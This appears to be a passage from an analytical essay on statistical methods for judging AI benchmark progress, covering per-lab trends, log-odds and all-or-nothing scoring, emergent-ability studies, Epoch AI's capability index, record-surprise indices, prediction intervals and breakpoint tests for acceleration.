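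One of these redrawn charts shows the overtaking effect inside a single lab. Without the Mythos models, Anthropic's line rises 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line, which rises 27 to 29. The two lines would soon cross, so at least one slope has to change. dprkay suggests that the smaller models are catching up by learning from the larger ones (distillation), but thinks this explains only part of the pattern. dprkay also acknowledges that the whole pattern may be noise, because the error bars are wide.

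### Measures that depend less on the leader

Per-lab trends are the most direct remedy, because a change of leader can't affect them, but each slope above is based on only two to ten models. A lab that hasn't released a large model for a while also appears to have slowed down. Google DeepMind's low slope in 2026 is an example. Its best score in August came from a Flash model, its smaller and cheaper line, and the September data contain no new Pro model after February.

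A lab's curve takes the best score across its product lines, so an analyst may also want to follow one named line of flagship models. This makes a clear difference for OpenAI, whose Pro variants use more computation per answer. The Pro version's lead over the standard model grew from 0.5 points for o3 and 0.3 for GPT-5 to 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. From o1 onwards, OpenAI's best scores rise by 13.5 points a year, while the scores of its main models alone rise by 11.5.

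Following a single line of models also helps explain the gap in records after June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.65 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, so it did not set a record even for OpenAI. But it improved on the standard GPT-5.5 by 2.4 points in eleven weeks. The list contains no Pro version of GPT-5.6.

The analyst should choose the flagship line before looking at the scores. Anthropic's Opus models gained 12.8 points a year from February 2024 to August 2025 and 15.9 from November 2025 to July 2026, a speed-up well short of doubling. But someone who regards Fable as the flagship since June would find a larger speed-up.

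Daily interpolation deals with bunched releases by fitting the trend to the height of the frontier on every day, rather than to one point per record. A record that stands for three months therefore counts for more than one that stands for two weeks, and the flat stretch since the last record is included. For the ECI frontier from 12 September 2024 to 13 August 2026, this gives a slope of 14.6 points a year, against 14.2 from the records alone, so bunching had little effect on that trend. Daily values add no new measurements, so a formula that treated 700 days as 700 independent scores would produce error bars that are far too narrow.

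An analyst can also track the median score of the leading models alongside the maximum. The table uses the best score so far from each of seven labs with models in the data throughout the period: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

| Date | Highest lab | Gain | Median lab | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Feb 2024 | 126.5 | – | 116.9 | – |
| 31 Aug 2024 | 130.0 | 3.5 | 127.5 | 10.6 |
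| 28 Feb 2025 | 142.7 | 12.7 | 136.2 | 8.7 |
| 31 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 7.3 | 144.4 | 8.3 |
| 28 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 6.2 | 147.2 | 2.7 |
| 13 Aug 2026 | 162.5 | 6.3 | 156.4 | 9.2 |

The maximum shows a burst in the six months after August 2024, when OpenAI introduced its reasoning models. The median rose by about 16 points a year over the whole period without a comparable burst, and its largest half-yearly gain came earlier, while other labs were catching up with GPT-4.

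One lucky score or one lab's release schedule has less effect on the median, but the median has its own bias. Models in the middle of this group are often open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that their developers tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If that tuning has increased over time, the median lab's true ability has risen more slowly than its score.

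## How the choice of scale creates or hides a jump

Counting records requires only the order of the scores. Judging whether a record is a large step, or whether progress has sped up, requires comparing the sizes of gains, which depend on the scale. The same results can show progress speeding up on one scale and slowing down on another.

### Percentage points and log-odds

The main alternative to a percentage score is its log-odds. For a model that solves a share p of the tasks,

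log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p)).

A rise from 80% to 90% is 0.81 log-odds units, and a rise from 98% to 99% is 0.70. The first gain is ten times larger in percentage points, but the two are almost equal in log-odds because each halves the failure rate. The more useful scale depends on the purpose. Someone who wants as many tasks as possible completed gains far more from the first improvement. For a system that runs unsupervised, either improvement doubles the average number of tasks between failures.

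In the made-up series below, a model line improves by exactly one log-odds unit per period.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% | 98.2% |

When plotted as percentages, progress appears to accelerate until the middle of the series and then slow down. The slowdown is a ceiling effect. Scores can't exceed 100%, so they flatten even if ability keeps rising. A similar effect occurs at the bottom, where bad and very bad models all score about zero. Epoch AI points out that models now improve so fast that they spend little time in the informative middle range of any one benchmark.

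Log-odds undo the flattening, but they also magnify noise near the ceiling. On a 500-task benchmark, solving one more task adds about 0.01 to the log-odds at a score of 80%, but 0.70 when the total rises from 498 to 499. The scale has much less effect on whether a gain exceeds the noise. If two models each take a separate set of 500 tasks, a lead of 99% over 98% is about 1.3 standard errors on either scale, and a lead of 90% over 80% is about 4.4.

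The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, so no model gets credit for them. A rise from 90% to 93% is a gain of 0.39 log-odds units on the raw scores, but 0.95 units if the scores are first divided by the achievable 95%.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Many benchmarks give credit for a task only if every step is right. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability q¹⁰.

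| Accuracy per step | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks solved | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 100% |

Accuracy per step rises evenly, but the last improvement adds 65 points to the score, almost twice as much as the previous four combined. A small benchmark makes the rise look even more sudden because it can hide low ability. A model with 50% accuracy per step would score zero on a 100-task benchmark 91% of the time.

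*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this arithmetic to explain emergent abilities, which seem to be absent in small models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. Other researchers had already suspected that scoring rules played a part, and Schaeffer and colleagues turned that suspicion into testable predictions.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply at the largest sizes. When the same answers were scored by roughly how many digits were wrong, the improvement was smooth. A larger set of test problems also showed that even the smallest models did better than chance.

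Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent appeared under one of two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model's top choice is correct. Schaeffer and colleagues also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image models, for example by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error fell below a cut-off. They add that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few might show apparent jumps by chance.

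### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out real emergent abilities, and later studies found some sudden changes that remain under smoother metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 language models and compared their test scores with their pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text. On four tests of exam questions and mathematics, models stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. On the two exam tests, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability each model gave the right answer.

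A third metric, the Brier score, gave a less clear result. It measures the squared error of a model's probabilities, and it improved even before the threshold. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better performance. For example, on a four-option question, a model that guesses at random with full confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75. The lower score is better, although neither model does better than chance. Performance climbed gradually past the threshold, so the study is better evidence of a bend in the curve than of a jump.

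*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers, varying the random seed, and found that the results fell into two clusters even on a continuous measure of error. If large models behave the same way, a lab that repeats a training run could get a sudden, real improvement by luck. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found sudden changes in several continuous measures at the same time. Both studies used small models, so they show that real jumps can happen, but not how common they are in frontier models.

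Schaeffer and colleagues' test for emergence also has a weakness. It divides the total rise in scores by the median step between models, so it can miss a single large jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 85/10 = 8.5, too low to count as emergent, despite a final step of 70 points.

An all-or-nothing metric may also be the right one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute depends partly on how a metric relates to mastery of the task. A computer program with one wrong step in ten may be useless, so its user sees a real jump in usefulness when every step is right, even if the model's skill at each step improved smoothly.

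### How the ECI puts benchmarks on one scale

The model that combines easy and hard benchmarks in the ECI resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate a person's ability and the difficulty of test questions together. Rearranging the ECI formula gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = s × (C − D),

where p is the expected score, C the capability, D the difficulty and s the slope. Capability is therefore a form of log-odds, with a shift and a stretch for each benchmark.

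Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy one, and Model C scores 50% on the hard one. Model B scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one, which are about 2 log-odds units above and below 50%, respectively. B is then about 2 units more capable than A, and C is about 2 units more capable than B. That puts C about 4 units above A, although the two were never run on the same benchmark. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the same scores would put C only about 1 unit above B.

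The original fit by Ho and colleagues covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs, so it relied heavily on such chains. It also made several assumptions:

- One number describes a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.
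- Each benchmark has the same difficulty and slope for every model, old or new.
- Each benchmark counts as one item, however many questions it contains. Splitting a benchmark in two would roughly double its weight.
- Every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and slope.

The data barely test the last assumption. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores against 86.4% for the S-curve. Yet going from 50% to 60% is as large a gain in ability as going from 80% to 90% on the straight line, while on the S-curve the second gain is twice the first. As *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out, ability in item response theory is a parameter of the assumed model, not the measured accuracy.

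The choice of benchmarks seems to matter less for the average trend. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the yearly gain usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 of their original units, around a main estimate of 0.55. But this test would not reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share.

### The "no good y-axis" argument

Some critics doubt that any of these units measures general capability. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that benchmark scores can rank models loosely and mark milestones, but can't show how much better one model is than another. A 20-point gain on a version of FrontierMath with 300 problems might mean that progress in mathematics has accelerated, or that the model has learned one skill that solves 60 similar problems. The post objects less to measures with natural units, such as METR's time horizon.

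Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, extends the objection to the time horizon, which was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, the gain between them was larger than all progress from zero to Opus 4.5, which Lewis considers implausible. The same gain is only 1.3 doublings.

The relative size of two gaps can vary greatly with the scale used. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 1.6 times as large as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In minutes of time horizon, it is about 30 times as large, according to Lewis. Yet many people were less impressed by the later gap than by the earlier one.

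Lewis also questions whether the ECI and the time horizon independently confirm that progress sped up in 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, areas that suited these models particularly well. These benchmarks may have tilted the ECI towards reasoning, so that progress in reasoning looked like faster progress in general.

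METR's task suite has a similar change in task type. Roughly the easiest quarter of its tasks are single software actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs that need many correct steps in a row. As in the ten-step example, a small gain per step can greatly raise the success rate on these longer jobs. The models' total score on the suite started to rise faster at about the point where they moved from the single actions to the longer jobs. If both measures shifted towards multi-step reasoning just as the models got better at it, both may contain the same artefact.

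The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and that WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, shows no speed-up. But steeper slopes alone would not distort the ECI, because it estimates a slope for each benchmark. Lewis acknowledges that the pattern also fits a real acceleration that the index measured correctly.

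One reader replied that basically everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with the criticism. Another argued that the ECI and the time horizon measure the same thing in different units, so steady growth in one is exponential growth in the other. Ho and colleagues provide some support for this: a straight-line fit from their capability scores to the logarithm of the time horizon had an R² of 0.85. That relationship explains why one chart looks straight and the other exponential, but it can't show which measure is proportional to capability or rule out a shared artefact.

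A third reader pointed out that even temperature has no obviously correct scale, and that engineers manage by testing which measurements predict the outcomes they need. A fourth suggested refitting the ECI with other curves, or only with benchmarks older than the models they score. Lewis, the main proponent of the artefact explanation, expected the 2024 speed-up to survive a change of curve and to shrink only mildly if the fit used only the older benchmarks.

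### What survives a change of scale

If a rescaling preserves the order of the scores, the same results are still records, so the record rate, the waits between records and Foster and Stuart's trend test do not change. But it can change the size of each gain and the slope of the trend. Any series of rising records forms a straight line on one such scale and accelerates on another.

Changing the scale also doesn't change how long labs take to match a given record, so one can ask whether they are catching up faster without settling how large an ECI point is. For example, OpenAI's o1 set an ECI record of 142.67 in December 2024, and the median of the seven labs compared earlier had passed that level by the end of August 2025, a lag of less than nine months.

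However, this protection covers only the final score. Rescaling the benchmarks inside an index can change which model leads it:

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Average score | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 60% | 79% | 2.15 |
| B | 90% | 70% | 80% | 1.52 |

B leads on the average percentage, but A leads on the average log-odds. A commenter on the LessWrong post proposed avoiding this dependence on scale by treating each benchmark as a set of contests between models and computing Elo ratings from wins and losses alone. Rescaling a benchmark would then leave the ratings unchanged, but a narrow win would count as much as a huge one.

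Testing for a jump or an acceleration requires choosing a scale, because the test compares new scores with an earlier trend. The analyst should therefore fix the scale before seeing the new scores, preferably one on which the trend has been straight and has predicted later results well. A sharp departure from the trend on such a scale shows that something has changed, although the change may be in the benchmarks rather than the models.

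## Testing whether one record is a jump

A new record suggests a jump only if it beats the old one by more than the earlier trend and ordinary luck would produce. *Evolution of athletic records* likewise argues that the margin over the old record is what matters in sport. Researchers have compared a new record's margin with the previous record's margin, margins on many other benchmarks, the yearly rate of progress, and the scatter of earlier scores around a trend line.

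### Solow and Smith's surprise index

In *How Surprising Is a New Record?* (2005), the statisticians Andrew Solow and Woollcott Smith measured surprise by dividing a record's margin by the margin of the record before it. Cook, a mathematician who explains the method on his website, writes the simplest version as

r = (y − y₁)/(y₁ − y₂),

where y is the new record, y₁ the one it beat and y₂ the one before that. The p-value is the probability of a ratio larger than r if all attempts are equal:

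P(R > r) = 2/(r + 2).

Eliud Kipchoge's 2022 marathon record was 30 seconds faster than the previous record, which had beaten the one before it by 78 seconds. The ratio of these margins, r, is 0.38, which gives a p-value of 0.84, so the 2022 margin was unremarkable. If the next record were 5 minutes faster, r would be 10 and the p-value 0.17. Cook treats the index as a rule of thumb because its assumptions don't hold for marathon times.

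The formula follows if the noise has an exponential tail, in which scores above any high threshold exceed it by the same average amount, b. Take the three highest of many equal attempts. Two scores lie above the third, each by b on average, and the lower of the two lies above it by only b/2 on average. The gap between the top two scores again averages b, independently of the lower gap. If the lower gap is g, the upper gap exceeds rg with probability exp(−rg/b). Averaging over g gives

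P(R > r) = ∫ (2/b) × exp(−2g/b) × exp(−rg/b) dg = 2/(r + 2).

A list of successive records needs a different formula, because the third-highest score may be a near miss that never held the record. In an exponential tail, each new record beats the old one by b on average, however high the old one was. Both margins then have the same mean, and the same calculation gives

P(R > r) = 1/(1 + r).

OpenAI's o1-mini raised the ECI record from 130.00 to 136.64, but the increase is not significant by either formula. The previous step was 1.20 points, so r is 5.5, and the p-value is 0.15 by the formula for successive records and 0.27 by Solow and Smith's. Using the actual third-highest score, which was 129.05 for a version of GPT-4o that set no record, raises r to 7.0 and lowers Solow and Smith's p-value to 0.22.

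The test has very little power because it compares the new margin with only one earlier margin. For significance at the 5% level, r must be at least 19 for successive records, or 38 by Solow and Smith's formula. To meet these thresholds, o1-mini would have needed a score of about 153 or 176, respectively. No model reached 153 for another 14 months, and 176 is higher than even the 174 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored in November 2026.

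A small previous margin can also make an ordinary record look surprising, as some of the ECI records show.

| Record | Margin | Previous margin | r | p-value, 1/(1 + r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 6.64 | 1.20 | 5.5 | 0.15 |
| o1 | 6.03 | 6.64 | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 2.49 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.77 | 0.29 | 9.6 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.16 | 2.33 | 1.4 | 0.42 |

Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest p-value of all 13 reasoning-model records, yet its score was a point below the straight line fitted to them. It looks surprising only because GPT-5 Pro had beaten GPT-5 by just 0.29 points. o1's margin was the second largest in the series, but it looks ordinary because it came right after the largest.

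Solow and Smith also extended the index to use more than two earlier records, which Cook expects would give much smaller p-values for a large improvement. With exponential margins, if the new margin is r times the average of the k margins before it, the p-value is

(1 + r/k)^(−k).

The four margins before o1-mini averaged 0.95 points, so r is 7.0 and the p-value falls to 0.018. But that calculation assumes every score is exact. If o1-mini's true score were at the lower end of its 90% interval, 132.97, the p-value would be 0.10.

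A low p-value also doesn't necessarily mean a jump. The calculation assumes equal attempts and ignores the time between records. The steady rise of the ECI contradicts the first assumption. As for timing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet set its record 38 days after GPT-4o, and o1-mini set the next one 84 days later. Per day, o1-mini's gain was only 2.5 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

Even an extreme margin may not mark a lasting improvement. In 1968 Bob Beamon long-jumped 8.90 metres and beat the world record by 55 centimetres, when the previous improvement had been 1 centimetre. With r = 55, the p-value is between 0.02 and 0.04. Yet Beamon never again jumped farther than 8.22 metres, and only one jump beat his record in the next quarter-century. The Universe of Discourse, a blog, attributes the record to high altitude, a tail wind and luck.

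### How much record margins normally vary

Data from many benchmarks give a better idea of what an ordinary margin looks like. Erdil and Sevilla fitted a model to the sizes of the improvements in their collection of machine-learning records. The fit used the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements. They held back the last improvement on each one as a test, which left 967 for the fit. The model is

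ln(size of improvement t) = α + β × ln t + ε,

where the size is the fall in the log-odds of an error, t counts the improvements on that benchmark, and ε is normally distributed. On average α is −1.545, with some variation between benchmarks, and β is −0.573.

The negative β means that successive improvements tend to get smaller. The first is typically e^(−1.545) = 0.21 log-odds units and the tenth 0.06. An improvement of 0.21 would raise a score of 80% to 83.2%, while one of 0.06 would raise it to 80.9%. On the held-out improvements, the model's average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, so the exact form of the decline remains uncertain.

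The random term matters more for detecting jumps. Its standard deviation is about 1, so the middle 95% of improvements at a given stage spans a factor of about e⁴, or 54. It is therefore normal for an improvement to be several times larger than the last one. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* estimates that about one in 50 improvements is more than ten times as large as recent ones.

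That figure is approximate. Erdil and Sevilla checked it using a factor of e², or about 7.4, instead of 10, and found that about 2% of the model's errors exceeded that factor. With the fitted standard deviation of 1.08, about one improvement in 60 should exceed ten times the typical size, and about one in 30 should exceed 7.4 times.

Large ratios are much more common when an improvement is compared with only the previous one, which may have been unusually small. The standard deviation of the difference between two random terms is √2 × 1.08 = 1.52, so a tenfold ratio should occur about once in 15 cases. The surprise index gives a similar answer, 1/(1 + 10), or once in 11. Based on the standard deviation, a ratio as large as o1-mini's 5.5 has a probability of 13%. The true probability for the ECI may be lower, because combining benchmarks averages out some of the scatter.

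The one-in-50 estimate is a base rate for large steps from all causes, including real breakthroughs, so it can show that a step is unusual but not how likely it is that the step came from luck. Erdil and Sevilla also left lasting changes of trend out of the model, because too few of their speedrunning series contained one. The data end almost three years before the first reasoning models, so the estimate may not hold for today's labs and benchmarks.

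### Years of earlier progress gained at once

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. It measured each one by how long the old trend would have taken to produce the same gain:

years gained = (new value − value predicted by the old trend)/(yearly gain of the old trend).

The world's longest bridge span grew from 577 feet in 1826 to 1,850 feet in 1929, or about 12.4 feet a year. At that rate, the record would have been 1,875 feet in 1931, but the George Washington Bridge opened that year with a span of 3,501 feet. The difference of 1,626 feet equals 132 years of progress at the earlier rate.

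AI Impacts counted a jump of 10 or more years of progress as substantial and one of 100 or more as large. Counting only cases where the earlier data formed a clear enough trend for the new value to depart from, it found 20 substantial jumps, 14 of them large. Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest, about 6,800 years of progress in the energy released per unit of weight. Some events count more than once. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, appears under three measures of building height.

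The stricter standard is necessary because the formula gives large numbers whenever earlier progress was slow. In 1569, Beauvais Cathedral raised the height record for existing freestanding structures from 151 to 153 metres. The record had grown by little more than a centimetre a year since prehistory, so those 2 metres count as 138 years of progress. AI Impacts didn't accept this as a clear jump. It also rejected the printing press, which counted as 180 years of progress in book production, because the earlier trend was unclear. These decisions are sensible but rely heavily on judgment.

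The choice between a straight and an exponential trend can change the result just as much. With an exponential trend for bridge spans, the George Washington Bridge would represent 54 years of progress instead of 132 and would no longer count as a large jump. For nuclear weapons, a straight trend would give 3.8 million years instead of 6,800.

The counts also can't show how often jumps occur, because people suggested some of the events as likely examples. The measure doesn't account for noise either, so a gain equal to 20 years of progress may be well within the usual scatter of one series but far outside that of another.

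AI Impacts' thresholds are too high to be useful for AI benchmarks. The non-reasoning ECI trend rose by 6.4 points a year, so a substantial jump would have to exceed it by 64 points, or ten years of progress at that rate. The whole rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2 is only 48 points. By comparison, o1-mini was 0.6 years ahead of the trend and o1 was 1.3 years ahead.

Dividing the years gained by the length of the old trend gives a fairer comparison. The result is 1.3 for the George Washington Bridge, 1.9 for the superconductor that raised the temperature record from 35 to 93 kelvin in 1987, and about 0.7 for o1. The o1 step is large for such a short series, though smaller than these historical examples.

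### How Epoch AI builds a prediction interval

A prediction interval takes account of the noise that AI Impacts' measure ignores. If the earlier trend still holds, the next observation should fall inside the interval with a stated probability, such as 90%. For a straight line through n earlier records, the textbook interval extends to each side of the line by

q × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²).

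Here s is the standard deviation of the records around the line, q is a multiplier from Student's t distribution, t is the date of the forecast, and t̄ is the average of the earlier dates tᵢ. The 1 under the square root accounts for the scatter of the new record, and the other two terms account for uncertainty about the line, which grows as the forecast moves away from the data.

This formula treats the earlier scores as exact. Epoch AI allows for errors in them by using its 500 resamples of the ECI data. In each resample d, it fits a new line with intercept a_d and slope b_d and measures the scatter s_d around it. It then averages the 500 resulting forecasts:

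P(next record ≤ x at date t) = (1/500) × Σ F_d((x − a_d − b_d × t)/s_d),

where F_d is the distribution function of Student's t for resample d. The 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of this average. A record therefore has a 5% chance of landing above the interval if the trend hasn't changed.

For 9 November 2026, resampling almost doubles the width of the interval. The textbook formula applied to the 13 reasoning-model records gives 165.4 to 170.4, while Epoch AI's resampling gives about 164.4 to 173.9. Epoch AI's interval also extends further above the line than below it, presumably because many of the resamples produce steeper trends.

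Within each resample, Epoch AI's method still uses s_d alone and omits the terms for uncertainty about the line, even though only 13 releases determine the slope. This makes the interval too narrow. Resampling may partly offset the error, because it adds new noise to scores that already contain some, which can inflate s_d and widen the interval.

### o1 against the non-reasoning trend

Epoch AI's non-reasoning trend runs through ten record holders, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Comparing the early reasoning models with this trend gives a mixed result at first.

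| Model | Release date | ECI | Trend | Upper limit of 90% interval | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 132.6 | 137.7 | Inside |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 134.3 | 139.2 | Above |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.72 | 134.9 | 139.8 | Inside |
| o3-mini | 31 Jan 2025 | 141.49 | 135.1 | 139.9 | Above |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 141.80 | 135.5 | 140.3 | Above |

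The surprise index gave the opposite ranking, with o1-mini more surprising than o1. The interval is more convincing because it uses the whole earlier trend, not just the last margin. It also helps distinguish o1 from a case like Beamon's. Two later models, one from a different lab, also scored above the upper limit, and DeepSeek-R1 came within 0.1 points of it. A lucky score for o1 wouldn't raise the other models' scores, although errors that affect all reasoning models could.

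This test was done in hindsight, however. The trend includes five non-reasoning records from September 2024 to February 2025 that nobody could have used to judge o1-mini on the day of its release. It also relies on ECI scores calculated in September 2026, partly from benchmarks that didn't exist then.

The later records make o1-mini look less surprising than it would have at the time. A line through only the five records before o1-mini rises by 2.3 points a year, compared with 6.4 for the full non-reasoning trend. It predicts 129.2 for o1-mini's release date, with a textbook 90% interval of 125.6 to 132.8. At 136.64, o1-mini is well above that range.

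With only five records, though, leaving out GPT-4 raises the prediction for o1-mini to 132.6, close to Epoch AI's trend. The prediction interval from the five records also doesn't account for measurement error, and its upper limit of 132.8 is barely below 132.97, the lower end of the 90% interval for o1-mini's score. A test run when o1-mini came out would have flagged it, but an analyst would have had good reason to wait for o1.

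Telling a one-off jump from a faster trend still requires a test of the slope.

### The records of autumn 2026

Epoch AI also projected its reasoning-model trend beyond the last record in the September data. The models of autumn 2026 can test this projection, since the trend was fitted without them.

Most of them fell inside the interval. From mid-August to the end of October, the interval always included scores from 164.0 to 169.8. That range covers Lee's figures for GPT-6 Astra (166) and Claude Fable 5.1 (164), and the later 169 for both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1 was close to the lower limit if it was released late in that period, but none of these scores suggests a jump above the trend.

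Claude Fable 5.2 is a borderline case. It scored 174 on 9 November, when the trend stood at 167.9 and the upper limit at 173.9. It exceeded the limit by 0.1 points, which is less than the rounding of its score. Barry's new scoring method also took effect after Epoch AI made its projection. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average, enough to put Fable 5.2 on either side of the limit.

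Uncertainty is also likely to be greater at the top of the scale. In the simple model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines an AI model's ECI to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% determines it only to within 4, because of the ceiling effect. Epoch AI limits this problem by rating only models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. But the September interval reflects the scatter of earlier, lower scores, so it may be too narrow for a model like Fable 5.2.

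Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 is above the trend but call it "just one data point". Its lead is 6.1 points, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year. That is notable, but a model this strong could plausibly have appeared without any change in the trend.

The test is also too weak to rule out a jump. In November 2026, a record had to beat the trend by 6 points to land above the interval. If a breakthrough had added 6 points to the next model, the test would have detected it only about half the time.

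### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm for one record in 20 when nothing has changed. Over m records, the expected number of false alarms is 0.05m, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^m. According to Epoch AI, the ECI combines 41 benchmarks, so an observer who tests every new record on each of them will soon run many tests.

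| Records tested | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 13 (the reasoning-model records on the ECI) | 0.65 | 49% |
| 41 (one record on each benchmark) | 2.05 | 88% |
| 205 (five records on each benchmark) | 10.25 | Over 99.9% |

The same model often sets records on several benchmarks at once, so false alarms tend to cluster. Clustering lowers the chance of at least one false alarm but does not lower the expected number. Alarms for one model on six related coding benchmarks are therefore much weaker evidence than six independent alarms.

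The most surprising record usually gets the most coverage, which makes the problem worse. When only chance is at work in m independent tests, the smallest p-value averages 1/(m + 1). For 41 records, that average is 0.024, so anyone who heard about only the most surprising one would probably consider it significant.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, even if the tests are correlated. For 13 records, each p-value would have to be below 0.0038. The surprise index could not meet that threshold in practice, because the new margin would have to be 259 times the previous one. For o1-mini, that would have meant a gain of more than 300 points.

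Whether o1's result is significant depends on how many tests one counts. Its distance above the non-reasoning trend was 1.7 times the distance to the upper limit. If the forecast errors follow a t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom (ten records minus two fitted parameters), the p-value is roughly 0.007. An analyst who had decided in advance to test only o1-mini and o1 would double this to 0.013, which is still significant. An analyst who had searched 13 records for the most surprising one would multiply it by 13, giving 0.09.

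The autumn 2026 models need the same caution. If the trend had not changed and the tests were independent, there would be a 19% chance that at least one of four models would land above its 90% interval. The tests aren't independent, because all four models are compared with the same projected line, and if that line is too low, several could land above it together. An analyst can reduce both problems by naming the measure, the trend and the next model to test before that model is released, and by treating alarms on all other records as reasons to investigate.

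## Testing whether progress has sped up

An acceleration is a change in slope, so a test for one needs several scores on each side of the change. The usual test compares how well a straight line and a line that bends once fit the scores. If the analyst picks the date of the bend by looking at the scores, an ordinary significance test will find far too many accelerations.

### Fitting a line with one bend

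The two-piece fit is

score = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − T),

where t is the date and T is the breakpoint. The last term is zero before T, so the slope is b before the breakpoint and b + d after it, and the two pieces meet at T. Analysts usually express the speed-up as a ratio of slopes, (b + d)/b.

That ratio is very sensitive to the early slope, so estimates of OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 ranged from twofold to sevenfold.

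For a given T, ordinary least squares gives a formula for the other three numbers. No such formula exists for T, so analysts try many dates and keep the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, as Hansen (2015) describes in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*.

The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, which is the special case d = 0. What matters is whether it fits better than noise alone would explain. A common measure is

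W = n × (S₀ − S₁)/S₁,

where n is the number of scores, S₀ is the sum of squared errors around the straight line and S₁ the sum around the bent one. In a long series with a date chosen in advance, W is roughly the square of d divided by its standard error. It then exceeds about 3.8 only one time in 20 if the slope never changed.

### Correcting for the search over dates

Searching over dates inflates W, just as picking the best of many attempts inflates a score. Each candidate date has its own W, and the date with the smallest squared errors also has the largest W, as *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) explains. Neighbouring dates give almost the same W, so 5,000 candidate dates amount to far fewer than 5,000 independent tries, but the inflation is still large.

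In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated thresholds for the largest W. The 5% thresholds below come from the corrected version, *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003).

| What may change | Date fixed in advance | Search over the middle 70% of the series | Search over the middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coefficient, such as the slope | 3.79 | 8.68 | 9.11 |
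| Two coefficients, such as level and slope | 5.97 | 11.72 | 12.17 |

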